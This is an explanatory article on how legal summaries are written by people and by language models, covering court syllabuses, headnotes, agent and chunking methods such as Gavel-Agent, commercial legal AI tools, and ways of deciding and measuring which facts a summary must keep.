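# AI summaries of legal documents: their use in legal practice and their value to laypeople

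## What legal summaries are and who relies on them

A legal summary is a short account of a longer legal text, such as a court decision, a statute or the full set of documents in a lawsuit. Lawyers use summaries to find and sort cases, journalists use them to report on the courts, and the public uses them to learn what the law requires. For two centuries, lawyers and court officers wrote them by hand. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft some of them, including summaries that courts publish on their websites.

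### Records, judgments and holdings

A civil lawsuit begins when one side, the plaintiff, files a complaint against another, the defendant. Both sides then file answers, evidence, and motions, which are requests for the judge to do something. The judge issues orders along the way and, unless the parties settle, a final decision. Together, these documents make up the case record, and the docket lists them all by date.

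Legal case records are long. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) collects about 4,500 American civil rights cases for research on automatic summaries. The cases average more than 75,000 words each, counting only the eight or nine documents per case that trained readers picked out as important. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a case that closed in 2025 and has only 14 documents, which together are about as long as five novels.

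A judgment, which Americans usually call an opinion, is a court's written decision with its reasons. Much of it is the history of the case or arguments the court rejects. The holding matters most to people outside the case because it is the legal conclusion that decides the case, and later courts may have to follow it. A holding depends on the facts of the case, so a summary that omits or misstates those facts can misrepresent the holding.

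The deposit case is an invented example. A tenant pays her landlord a deposit of 1,200. He registers it late, and she sues. Under the statute, which is also invented, a tenant can receive a penalty only if she first sent a written demand, as this tenant did. The court orders the landlord to pay her a penalty of 3,600. Four weeks later, a court suspends the order while he appeals. The record has 40 documents and about 225,000 words, which is unrealistically long for a deposit dispute but ordinary for a large lawsuit.

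Suppose a summary of the case reads "late registration means a penalty". This is true of her case, but it misleads every tenant who sent no demand, because the demand was a dispositive fact, meaning the outcome would have been different without it. Even a flawless summary of the judgment would be out of date after four weeks, because the suspension is in a different document.

### The summary and the text with legal force

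Courts generally follow judgments and ignore summaries of them, even summaries by the court's own staff. The US Supreme Court issues its opinions with a syllabus, a summary written by its Reporter of Decisions. In a note attached to revised opinions and reproduced on its *Table Information* page, the court warns that the syllabus "constitutes no part of the opinion of the Court".

That warning goes back to a 1906 case, *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.*, in which the federal government relied on the syllabus of an earlier case, *Hawley v. Diller*. The court rejected the argument because the syllabus had misstated the scope of the decision. Wagner (2013), a former Reporter of Decisions, recounts this in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* and adds that lawyers in his own time still asked whether they could cite the syllabus instead of the opinion. The question alarmed him because it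 implied that the two differed.

John Chandler Bancroft Davis, the reporter who wrote the *Hawley* syllabus, had earlier written the syllabus for *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). In it he stated that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection. The opinion did not address the point, but the Chief Justice had told counsel before argument that all the justices held this view. When Davis wrote to check his wording, the Chief Justice confirmed it and left him to decide whether to print it. Later decisions, one as recent as 1978, cited the case as authority for corporate personhood, so the syllabus helped to make law on a question the Court had avoided in its opinion. Wagner concludes that a syllabus writer must include only what is in the decision.

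Almost everywhere, someone who relies on a summary is trusting the person who wrote it. West Virginia is one exception. The state constitution requires the Supreme Court of Appeals to put new points of law in its syllabus, according to the court's *About the Opinion List*, so a lawyer there can rely on a syllabus point as law.

### Human summaries and what they cost

The oldest common form is the headnote, a short summary at the top of a judgment. In the United States, the best-known headnotes are those of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Each one states a single point of law and links to the passage behind it. The company's instructions for writing them became public in a copyright suit, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes them in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The company told its editors to stay within 800 characters where possible,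 generally follow the court's own language, include only the essential facts, and write so that a reader can understand the note without the opinion. That limit leaves ample room for a condition such as "if the tenant first sent a written demand", but it takes skill to recognize that the condition is essential.

This work takes a large staff. *Caselaw taxonomy and the evolution of the legal system* (Elstad, 2022) reports that Thomson Reuters has about 1,500 attorney-editors across its legal products and adds over 490,000 headnotes a year. The editors also maintain statutes and indexes, so these figures don't show how much labor each headnote takes. In September 2026, Montgomery-Reeves and two fellow judges of a federal appeals court held that copyright protects the headnotes, and that the start-up ROSS had infringed it by using 2,243 of them to train a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters claims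 no copyright in the opinions themselves, so anyone may copy those, but access to the headnotes requires a subscription.

Supreme Court syllabuses are free. Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) write in *CaseSumm* that a syllabus has to give the facts, the lower-court history, the legal question and the answer. They measured thousands of syllabuses and found that since 1980 the average syllabus has had 731 words and the average opinion 4,151. The chambers of the justice who wrote the opinion approve the syllabus before publication. Wagner drafted syllabuses for the Court, and most of the justices he worked with wanted them as short as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, however, often added facts and reasoning to his drafts because she believed that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read only the syllabus.

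The UK Supreme Court writes press summaries of its judgments for a wider public. Its judicial assistants, lawyers who work for the justices, draft a summary once a judgment is final, according to Counsel's *Being a judicial assistant at the Supreme Court*. Under the court's *Judicial Assistant Recruitment 2026-27 Job Description*, the summaries should be in "legally accurate, plain English". They are two or three pages long, for judgments that often run to many tens of pages.

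A recent example is the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026). Six animal rights protesters had blocked the road to a dairy for about four hours, and prosecutors charged them with obstructing the public in the exercise of a public right. The court ordered their acquittal because the road was private and the public had no right to use it. Someone who read only that the court had acquitted protesters for blocking a road would learn nothing useful about blocking a highway and might well be misled. The press summary guards against this by explaining the difference between a private road and a highway. It also mentions other offences that the prosecution could have tried to add, and gives paragraph numbers so readers can check each step. It ends by calling the full judgment "the only authoritative document".

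All of these forms condense a judgment, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a free website based on the work of law students and lawyers, condenses whole lawsuits. According to the Clearinghouse's *How we process cases*, its staff collect the docket, the complaint, the published opinions and any decrees or settlements they can get, and then write up what happened. Each case can have a long summary of about 650 words, a short one of about 130 and a single sentence of about 25. Writers use a checklist of facts to include where they apply, such as the filing date, the remedy the plaintiff wanted and the terms of any settlement.

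A typical summary takes an expert one to four hours. According to Shen and colleagues, an inexperienced student needs one or two hours for a case where little has happened yet and two to four for a more developed one, while an experienced attorney needs ten or more for an unusually complex one. At one to four hours each, the roughly 4,500 cases in their collection represent 4,500 to 18,000 hours of reading and writing. A second person reviews every draft, and open cases need revisiting, sometimes for decades. Reviewers more often check the draft for gaps and implausible events than go back through the docket, so they can miss an omission that isn't apparent from the draft itself.

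Dou and colleagues report that the site has over 250,000 visitors a year. Few organisations could pay for the same treatment of ordinary housing or debt cases, which is the main practical argument for having AI draft the summaries.

### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and summarise. It processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the deposit case is about 300,000 tokens long. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, for example to search a record or open documents, until it finishes a task.

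The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal, the Canadian province's highest court, began a trial of AI-drafted summaries in October 2024 and now publishes them regularly. The model writes the first draft, court staff edit it, and the judge who wrote the decision approves it before it goes into the headnote. Lexum, which supplies the software, calls the method faster and more cost-effective but gives no hours or error counts. A Supreme Court syllabus goes through the same human check, but a person writes the first draft.

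Drafts can contain three kinds of error. An omission is something the source establishes that the summary should include but doesn't, such as the tenant's written demand. A fabrication is something in the summary that has no basis in the source, such as a claim that the landlord had lost two earlier cases when the record mentions none. A misstatement is an incorrect account of something in the source, such as giving the penalty as 1,200, which was the deposit.

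Misstatements in law often come from losing track of who said what. *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries* (Tan, Grail and Quartey, 2024) gives the example of an appeal court that disagreed with a lower court's conclusion that certain online listings "were not targeted at UK consumers". If that sentence is split into separate facts, one of them becomes "the listings were not targeted at UK consumers", which is the view the appeal court rejected. Human experts make mistakes too. In the Clearinghouse's long summary of a discrimination suit against Ford, the company agrees to pay $8.55 million and also to adopt a new selection process for apprentices, but in the one-sentence version, Ford pays the $8.55 million "to redesign its selection process".

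Dou and colleagues found that the models they tested were more prone to leaving out key information than to fabricating it, although fabrications have had most of the publicity. Omissions are also harder to catch, because a reader can look up a doubtful statement but has nothing on the page to show that a condition is missing.

### What each reader needs

A litigator, a lawyer who conducts lawsuits, needs only a rough idea of each case when sorting through search results. ICLR, the publisher of the Law Reports in England, offers AI summaries of about 100 words for this purpose and tells subscribers that they are not headnotes and should not be cited in court. A litigator who means to rely on a case needs a summary that gives the holding with its conditions, the current state of the proceedings, and where each point appears in the record. The tenant's lawyer who misses the suspension may tell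 her to expect money that is not coming, and another tenant's lawyer who misses the demand files a claim that must fail. Such mistakes put the lawyer's standing with the court at risk as well as the client's money, but a lawyer knows how to check the judgment.

Journalists work to a deadline and need to know who won, why, how widely the decision applies and whether it is still in force. An error in a news story reaches all its readers and may be unfair to the people it names. The statement "Landlord must pay 3,600" was accurate on the day of the judgment but wrong a month later. Reporters also have less time for each case than they once did. Slaw's *Supreme Court of Canada Will Start Publishing Plain Language Case Summaries* reported that the chief justice told staff fewer journalists were covering the court than ever and called the new summaries "an attempt to fill the gap".

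A layperson usually wants to know whether a legal document applies to them and what they have to do. The answer is often in the conditions and deadlines, which are the easiest things to cut when a writer is trying to be brief and clear. Some of these readers are self-represented litigants, who conduct a court case without a lawyer and will act on what they read with nobody to correct them. The same summary may have to serve both them and professionals. CanLII, a Canadian legal information service, wants its AI summaries to work for a lawyer in a hurry and for "someone who has never read a judgement before", according to the Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law*. A lawyer who reads "late registration means a penalty" will probably check the statute for conditions, but a tenant has no reason to, and may go to court without having sent a letter that her claim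 depends on.

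## How automated summarisers work, from single pass to agent

The record of the deposit case has 40 documents and about 300,000 tokens, and most readers want a one-page summary. A program can produce one in four main ways. It can give a language model the whole record at once, feed the record to the model in pieces, search for passages that look relevant, or let the model decide which documents to open. These methods fail in different ways, and real systems often combine them.

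### The whole record in one prompt

The simplest method is to put every document into one prompt, the text given to the model, and ask for a summary. The prompt must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In 2023 GPT-4's window was 8,000 tokens, or about 20 pages. Developers had to split anything longer, process the pieces separately and combine the answers, as Hron recalls in *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2025). Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel. By 2025 most leading models had windows of 128,000 to a million tokens or more, and the deposit case fits easily into the larger ones.

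Because the model has all the documents at once, it can connect the penalty in the judgment with the later order that suspends it. The method also takes little compute, because the model reads each document only once. Dou and colleagues used it to summarise civil rights cases. They gave the model all the documents in a case, along with definitions of 26 kinds of information to include where they applied. They asked for a factual narrative and told the model to leave out anything the documents did not contain. If a case was too long for a model's context window, they cut text proportionally from the end of every document. This could remove the ruling from a court order, since the ruling often comes at the end.

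The typical failure is omission, even when the whole record fits in the model's context window. Hron writes that a model's effective window, the length it handles reliably, is often much smaller than the advertised one and shrinks as the task gets harder. In Thomson Reuters' tests, most models could find one or a few facts in several hundred thousand tokens. They missed more when they had to track many different facts and return them all, which is what a case summary requires. Thomson Reuters therefore splits some documents even when they would fit. Hron gives no figures for this, but Dou and colleagues also found that as cases grew longer, models' summaries covered less of what the experts had included.

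One remedy is to ask the model for less at a time. In a separate experiment on extracting facts, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the full record and asked for each of the 26 items in a separate call. This was more accurate than asking for all 26 together, but the model has to read the record 26 times, which comes to 7.8 million tokens for the deposit case.

### Reading in chunks with a running list

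A program can also split the record into chunks and have the model read them in order while it keeps a list of facts. Dou and colleagues used chunks of 16,000 tokens. At each step the model received the next chunk and the list so far, and returned the list with any new facts added. They again ran the process separately for each of the 26 items.

At 16,000 tokens per chunk, the 300,000-token deposit case would fill 19 chunks. Asking 26 separate questions about each chunk takes 19 × 26 = 494 model calls. The calls include the same 7.8 million tokens of court text as before, but each one also includes the instructions and the running list, which adds to the cost.

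In return, every page gets read. This helps most with facts that come up once, late in a long record, as settlements usually do. Dou and colleagues compared the running lists with summaries that five leading models wrote from whole records. They measured recall, the share of the content in an expert's summary that also appears in the model's version. Recall averaged 28.2 percentage points higher for the lists, with gains of 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases. Part of this gain must come from the format, because summaries have to be kept short and lists don't.

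The weakness is that mistakes stay on the list. Suppose the second chunk contains the tenant's complaint, which alleges that the landlord never registered the deposit, and the model records this as a fact. In the fifteenth chunk, the judge finds that the landlord registered it late. The model is instructed to keep existing entries and add new ones, so the list now contains both versions. The person or program that writes the summary from the list then has to notice the conflict and work out which entry came from the judge.

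### Retrieving selected passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model reads only a small part of the record. The software splits documents into passages and stores them in a search index. When a user asks a question, it finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model. RAG is the practical choice for a collection as large as all published case law, and it works well for narrow questions such as the name of a witness.

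Hron's example of a question that retrieval handles badly is "Did the defendant contradict himself in his testimony?" To answer it, the model has to compare each statement with all the others, but a search is likely to return only passages where somebody talks about contradictions. In Thomson Reuters' internal tests, giving the model the full text, split into chunks if extremely long, generally worked better than retrieval for most tasks on a user's own documents. CoCounsel 2.0, the version Hron describes, therefore reserved retrieval for searching large collections.

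Summarising has a similar problem, because a summary answers many questions and the writer may not know in advance which ones matter. In the deposit case, a search for why the landlord had to pay will turn up plenty about late registration. The tenant's written demand decided the case, but the search could miss it because its text may look nothing like the query. It might be a two-line letter, attached to a witness statement, that asks for her money back without mentioning registration or penalties.

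### Gavel-Agent

Dou and colleagues built Gavel-Agent to work roughly the way people work with case files, by skimming the titles, opening what looks important and searching for key words. It takes a set of court documents and a checklist, and fills in the checklist with facts from the documents.

Dou and colleagues built Gavel-Agent to help evaluate summaries, not to write them. The facts it takes directly from the record could serve as the reference where no expert has written a summary. The researchers leave writing summaries from the completed checklist to future work. The agent's design is still relevant to summarisation, because any agent that summarises a record has to find the facts first.

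The language model at the centre of the system has six tools:

- **List documents** gives the type and length of every document in the record.
- **Read document** opens up to 10,000 tokens from a chosen point in one document.
- **Search documents** looks for a text pattern, such as "Case No.", in one document or all of them and returns each match with 100 to 1,000 tokens of context.
- **Get checklist** retrieves what the agent has recorded so far.
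- **Append to checklist** adds new values to an item.
- **Update checklist** replaces all the values for an item, either to correct them or to mark the item "Not Applicable".

The model chooses one action per turn. In the deposit case, it might list the 40 documents, open the judgment, record the penalty of 3,600, and then search for "suspend" and find the later order. But if that order has an uninformative title and uses "stay" instead, the agent may never open it. A program that reads every chunk can't miss an entire document this way.

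Every value on the checklist needs a word-for-word quotation as evidence, along with the document's name and the quotation's location in it. This makes a wrong value much easier to trace, but a quotation doesn't guarantee that the value is right. For example, the tenant's complaint could be quoted accurately to support the claim that the landlord never registered the deposit, even if that claim were false.

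The agent also needs evidence to mark an item "Not Applicable". For a settlement, it must find something in the record that rules one out, not merely fail to find one. One example in the agent's instructions is a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again. This is a poor example, because American parties who settle privately often end the lawsuit with that kind of dismissal.

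Agents usually keep every action and its result in the prompt. With a long record and more than 50 actions, the prompt becomes unmanageable, so Gavel-Agent rebuilds it after each action. The new prompt contains the instructions, the definitions of the checklist items, a list of documents showing which parts the agent has read, an overview of the checklist and a history of up to 100 actions. The last five actions appear in full, and earlier ones are shortened to notes such as "read 3,000 tokens".

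This saves a lot of space, but it makes early judgments about relevance hard to undo. The agent must record useful facts as it reads them, and it is instructed not to reread passages. Suppose it reads the tenant's letter at step 4 and doesn't record what it says. At step 20, it reads in the judgment that the penalty requires a written demand. By then the letter is no longer in the prompt, and the history shows only that the agent read it.

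Dou and colleagues tried the system with one agent for all 26 items, with nine agents for groups of related items, and with 26 agents for one item each. The 26-agent version worked best. They attribute the single agent's poor results to the length of the task, and the counts of tool calls fit that explanation. Using Qwen3 30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, the single agent made about 19 calls per case on average, of which 10 or 11 opened a document. It therefore read at most about 105,000 tokens, which would leave two-thirds of the deposit case unopened. The 26 agents together made about 164 calls per case, of which about 64 opened a document, though some of them will have read the same pages.

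The model also changed how the agents worked. With GPT-oss 20B, another small downloadable model, 69% to 79% of the calls were pattern searches. With Qwen3, the agents mostly read the documents directly and made far fewer calls.

### Extraction results and costs

Dou and colleagues compared the methods on 40 cases with expert summaries. Trained annotators had listed what each summary contained for the 26 items, which gives 1,040 items in all. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines recall with precision, the share of what a method extracted that matches the annotators' list. In the table, "extra" items are those a method filled in although the expert summary had nothing on them, and "missed" items are those it left blank although the summary had something.

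| Method | Model | Score | Tokens | Extra items | Missed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, one question at a time | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | about 4.4 million | 107 | 49 |
| Gavel-Agent, 26 agents | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 2.8 million | 102 | 39 |
| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | about 6.8 million | 188 | 15 |

The token counts appear to be averages per case. Dou and colleagues report the 2.8 million figure directly. The other two follow from their statement that the agents used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 and 59% fewer than the chunk-by-chunk run.

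Chunk-by-chunk reading left out very little but produced many false entries. Some courts appoint a monitor to report on whether a defendant is obeying an order. In 38 of the 40 cases, the expert summary mentioned no such reports. The chunk-by-chunk method listed monitor reports in 29 of those 38, GPT-4.1 in 22 and the agents in none.

The agents and the chunk-by-chunk run used the same model, so the 4.7-point difference between them is good evidence for the agent design. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is weaker evidence because both the method and the model differ. Cost kept Dou and colleagues from running the agents on the strongest commercial models, and newer ones have come out since. The ranking might well change with a model that can keep track of more facts at once.

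All three scores are far below the 72.2 that GPT-5 reached when it extracted the items from the expert summaries. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which penalises a method for including a true fact that the expert left out of the summary. In one case, the federal government's suit against Idaho over emergency abortions, the agent recorded as a settlement term that each side would pay its own legal fees. The expert summary doesn't mention this, and the researchers' comparison labels it a hallucination, meaning a fabrication. But the term is routine when parties agree to drop a case, and the agent had to quote a passage in support.

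The agent also made a serious omission in the same case. Courts blocked part of Idaho's abortion law, suspended the block and reinstated it, more than once. The expert summary gives the periods when each order was in force, but the agent recorded no duration for any of them. A doctor in Idaho would have needed to know those periods. The expert summaries gave settlement terms in 12 of the 40 cases, and the agents left that item blank in seven of those 12.

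Dou and colleagues also tried the agents on ten medical reviews, changing only the checklist. The agents scored 39.5, the best result of any method, and used 77% fewer tokens than reading everything. A court or charity with other kinds of documents could probably adapt the design the same way if it has someone who can write a good checklist.

### Fixed workflows for single judgments

A single judgment is much shorter than a case record, so the program doesn't have to choose what to open, but it still has to identify which parts matter. Sadikot and Jain (2025), in *Legal Document Summarization*, built two systems that divide this work into stages and tested them on 50 Indian judgments. They call the systems agentic workflows, but the stages always run in the same order, so neither system is an agent in the sense of choosing its own steps. They preferred this design because it is more predictable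 and easier to inspect.

The first system, LexA, has three stages, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model:

1. It splits the judgment into its numbered paragraphs. The model labels each as facts, legal issues, arguments, reasoning, ruling or procedural history, and rates its legal significance from 1 to 10.
2. The model picks out events and puts them on a timeline. Filings, judgments, appeals and important motions count as major events, while notices, adjournments and the submission of documents count as minor ones.
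3. The model writes a summary in sections from the highly rated paragraphs and the major events, keeping the court's wording where it can. The target is 25 to 30% of the original length, or at least 1,250 words for a judgment of 5,000.

LexA saves a file after each stage, so a reviewer can find out where something went wrong. For example, a paragraph that gets a low rating in the first stage may never reach the third. The tenant's written demand would be at risk because it is a kind of notice, which a model could easily classify as a minor event.

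The other system, SemA, is designed to write a single readable paragraph of 150 to 300 words. It extracts the basic details of the case, identifies the sections of the judgment, summarises each section, builds a timeline that links events to the arguments they support, and then writes the paragraph from these. Anything missing from the section summaries will probably be missing from the final paragraph.

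On average, LexA took 52 seconds and cost $0.03 per judgment, while SemA took 71 seconds and cost $0.04. Three final-year law students rated the summaries from 1 to 10. LexA scored 8.1 for completeness, SemA 7.5 and human summaries 8.9. The test was small, as were the differences in score. Each student rated different judgments, so it is unclear what the paper's figure for agreement between the students measures.

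In their error analysis, Sadikot and Jain found failures in 22 of the 50 cases. Six involved disputes with more than five parties, where the systems could confuse the parties or miss secondary issues. In a corporate dispute with seven parties, SemA attributed an argument to the wrong party. LexA matches arguments to parties paragraph by paragraph, which is meant to prevent this error.

Other researchers use fixed stages to improve the output of small models, which are cheaper to run but more likely to fabricate when prompts are long. *Extract-Explain-Abstract*, by Chheda, Ghaisas and colleagues, describes a three-stage method, also for Indian legal documents, that begins by dividing the text into parts such as facts, issues and arguments.

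### What commercial products do

Large AI companies have recently started selling tools for lawyers. OpenAI launched a version of GPT-6 for legal research in September 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. Microsoft followed in October with more than 20 legal skills for its Copilot assistant, including contract review and drafting. It was the fourth AI giant in five months to build products for the legal market, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*. Summarising is rarely the main selling point. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of research systems and products, sorts them into five areas of work, from legal search to office administration, and has no separate area for summaries. In practice, a summary is often a step towards something else, such as a brief.

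CoCounsel has moved from fixed tasks to an agent. In its first generation, users chose a "skill", set up a workflow or wrote a detailed prompt, and got results one task at a time (LawSites, *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal*, 2026). Hron writes in *Rebuilding for the Agent Era* (2026) that the company kept adding skills, and that users had to learn which ones existed and how to combine them. In the new version, a lawyer describes the matter in ordinary language. The system proposes a plan, which the lawyer can change, then chooses its tools and adapts as it finds new information.

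Thomson Reuters released this version in the United States in August 2026. It built the product on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes the product as engineered to work "at the level of a senior associate". In March, Hron had reported that it completed 76% of the company's test tasks from start to finish. The tests included hundreds of demanding, realistic tasks in research, drafting and analysis, and legal experts reviewed the results. Hron doesn't say how many of the failed tasks involved summaries or what went wrong.

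For large sets of documents, CoCounsel has a more rigid method, Tabular Analysis. A lawyer can ask up to 100 questions about as many as 10,000 documents and receives the answers in a table. Like asking about each checklist item separately, this has the advantage that every document gets opened. The lawyer still has to connect the rows. In the deposit case, one row would give a penalty of 3,600 and another would give an order suspending payment, which changes what the penalty means.

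Since August, a column in the table can also contain exact quotations instead of the model's own wording. The software checks each quotation against the document, and clicking the cell opens the source with the passage highlighted, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026). This should prevent many misstatements, but it helps less with omissions.

Harvey, a competitor, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to analyse and draft from court information, law firms' documents and case law, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey has also partnered with PacerPro, a court data company. This lets litigation teams use Harvey to access their firm's complete litigation record, including cases now on the docket, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* (2026). For summaries of open cases,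 such a connection may matter as much as the choice of model, because no program can report a later order it never receives, such as the one suspending the landlord's payment.

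## Deciding what a summary must contain

An AI summary of all 40 documents in the deposit case must leave out nearly everything to fit on one page. Telling the program to keep "the key facts" gives it little guidance, because the landlord, a reporter and the next tenant would each choose different ones. A more exact instruction starts with the facts that decided the case.

### Testing whether a fact decided the case

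A fact was dispositive if changing it, with the law and the other facts kept the same, would have changed the court's decision. The tenant's written demand was dispositive because she would have lost without it. She would still have won if she had filed her claim on a Thursday instead of the Monday before, so the summary can leave out the filing date.

The person applying the test has to choose a realistic change. If tenants had one year to sue, a filing date 13 months after the breach would matter. The test also fails when a court has two independent grounds for its decision. Suppose the statute also penalised landlords who hide where they keep a deposit, and this landlord had done so. The tenant would still win if either breach were removed, so neither passes the test, yet a summary that omitted both would not explain why she won. Removing both at once solves this problem.

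*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states the test formally and tries it on language models. Here f(x) is a model's answer in case x, and τ is an edit to the case. An irrelevant edit should not change the answer, so f(τ(x)) = f(x), while a relevant edit should change it to the new correct answer. In criminal law, relevant edits include changes to whether the defendant acted intentionally or in self-defence. Changes to the defendant's wealth or the wording of the case are irrelevant.

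The models had to name the statutes that applied to Chinese criminal cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should, but when the researchers added misleading text with no legal relevance, it kept its answer only about 6% of the time. A model that changes its answer this readily will often change it when it should, so the 0.74 is weak evidence that it can tell which facts matter. The researchers' own system, which uses a logic program to check each statute's conditions, kept its answer 26% of the time despite the misleading text. Naming statutes is a different task from summarising, but a model that can't tell which facts affect the outcome will probably struggle to decide which ones to keep in a summary.

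People usually find dispositive facts by working backwards from the court's reasoning. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of how models advise laypeople on Chinese civil disputes, two legal experts examined 50 judgments that each depended on two disputed points. For each point, they picked out the details in the court's account of the facts that were needed to reach any conclusion, then checked each other's choices.

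This method ties every fact to a point of law, but it starts from what the parties disputed. If the landlord never denied receiving the tenant's letter, the judgment may deal with it in half a sentence, and the method could miss it, even though it is what another tenant most needs to see. A summary that other people will act on therefore has to cover the conditions in the statute as well as the points in dispute. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of models on court work, defines omission this broadly, as leaving out facts, precedents or provisions that are "legally constitutive of the applicable standard". Omission was a dominant risk across the 13 models it tested.

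### Why models miss decisive facts

A decisive fact may take up very little of the record. The tenant's letter is one document in 40, and the judgment may mention it once, near the end. The parties' names, the address of the flat and the size of the deposit appear in many filings. Anyone who judges importance by repetition will keep those details and leave out the letter.

The results for civil rights cases fit this explanation. The best model Dou and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was most reliable on the filing date, which seldom decides a case. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on that item, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements, which usually come up late in the record. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the low scores rest on few examples, and a date is also easier to get right than a list of terms.

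Models also write summaries that are too short, especially for long cases. For the shortest cases, about 32,000 tokens, the human summaries averaged 470 words and Gemini's 405. For the longest, about 512,000 tokens, the human average rose to 1,339 words and Gemini's only to 560. When a summary covers 16 times as much material in only 155 more words, a fact that appears once is likely to be left out. A specification should therefore allow longer summaries for longer cases.

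### The 26-item checklist

Dou and colleagues took their checklist from *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a set of long writing tasks from nine professional fields. Ruan and Nair's team spent about 11 hours with legal researchers deciding what a summary of a civil rights lawsuit should contain. Dou and colleagues later refined the definitions and sorted the items into nine groups.

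| Group | Items | In the deposit case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Filing date; parties; class action or individual plaintiffs; type of lawyer on each side | One tenant against her landlord |
| Legal foundation | Cause of action; statutory or constitutional basis; remedy sought | A claim for a penalty under the deposit statute |
| Judge | Name | The judge's name |
| Related cases | Consolidated cases; other related cases | None |
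| Filings and proceedings | Important filings; rulings on them; reported opinions; trials; appeals | The judgment and the landlord's appeal |
| Decrees | Terms; dates; duration | The order to pay 3,600, its date and its suspension |
| Settlements | Terms; date; duration; whether a court enforces it; disputes over enforcement | None |
| Monitoring | Monitor's name; monitor's reports | None |
| Context | Factual basis | Late registration and the written demand |

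Some of the definitions distinguish terms that are often confused. The cause of action is the legal route someone uses to sue, while the statutory or constitutional basis is the right that the defendant allegedly violated. A decree is a court order, and a settlement is an agreement between the parties. A summary that confuses a decree with a settlement may lead readers to think that a court imposed terms the defendant agreed to.

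A checklist protects well against forgetting a whole category, because a writer who reaches "appeals" has to look for an appeal. The definition of decree dates includes any date on which a court suspended an order, so a careful writer would find the suspension in the deposit case.

The checklist doesn't show which items matter most. Under Ruan and colleagues' scoring, a summary loses as much for leaving out the judge's name as for leaving out the factual basis. Ten of the 26 items concern decrees, settlements and monitors, while a single item covers all the facts, including the written demand, the late registration and the sums of money.

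The checklist also has no items for the court's reasoning, dissents, or questions the court left open. A writer could fill in every line for the deposit case without explaining why the tenant won. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the checklist, 6.8 on average, including basic ones such as whether the case was closed.

These choices suit the Clearinghouse, whose readers follow long lawsuits against prisons, schools and police forces, where the terms of an order and the defendant's compliance can matter for years. A housing charity would need a different list, with the conditions for a claim at the top.

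### Specifying by role and argument

A summary of a single judgment can follow the judgment's structure. Judges usually set out the facts, state the issue, give their reasoning and rule, and both of Sadikot and Jain's systems divide judgments into similar parts. *TriBench-Ko* requires a summary to keep the statutes and precedents the court applied, its findings of fact, and the chain of reasoning that leads to the holding.

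In the deposit case, the facts are that the landlord registered late and the tenant sent a demand. The issue is whether she is entitled to a penalty. The reasoning is that the statute requires both a breach and a demand, and the ruling is that he must pay 3,600. The demand is both a fact and a step in the reasoning, so a summary that sets out every step must include it. This is the main advantage of this approach over the checklist. The main disadvantage is that it covers only the judgment, so it omits the later suspension.

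*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) measures how much of a judgment's argument a summary retains. Its method, Argument Representation Coverage, uses 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators marked the sentences that state an issue, a reason or a conclusion. Those sentences make up less than 8% of the judgments but about two-thirds of the human-written summaries. In the 40 computer graphics articles used for comparison, about 74% of the text is argument.

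A language model breaks each important argument into small facts. Another call to a model then checks whether the summary covers, omits or misstates each fact. An argument's score is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average over all the arguments.

One of the cases concerned a warrant to search a house for weapons allegedly used in an attempted armed robbery. The court upheld the warrant. A model's summary covered one of three facts about the issue, one of three about the reason, and the whole conclusion. Its score was the average of the three parts, (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.56. A reader would learn that the warrant was valid but not what the police were looking for.

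Elaraby and Litman tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best averaged 0.725 on the full set of judgments. The human summaries scored 0.98, but a near-perfect score was expected because the important arguments came from those same summaries. On the graphics articles, the best model scored about 0.80, nearly as high as the human summaries. Legal text was harder, probably because the arguments are thinly spread. Depending on the model, the summaries of judgments omitted 28% to 47% of the facts and got only 3% to 6% wrong.

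After an adjustment for how common each of the three roles was, all but the two smallest of the eight models covered conclusions best, and seven of the eight covered issues worst. In this collection, the "issue" often includes the events behind the dispute, as in the warrant case, so a summary that omits it can also omit the facts that decided the case. In the deposit case, a summary with this weakness would report the penalty but leave out the demand.

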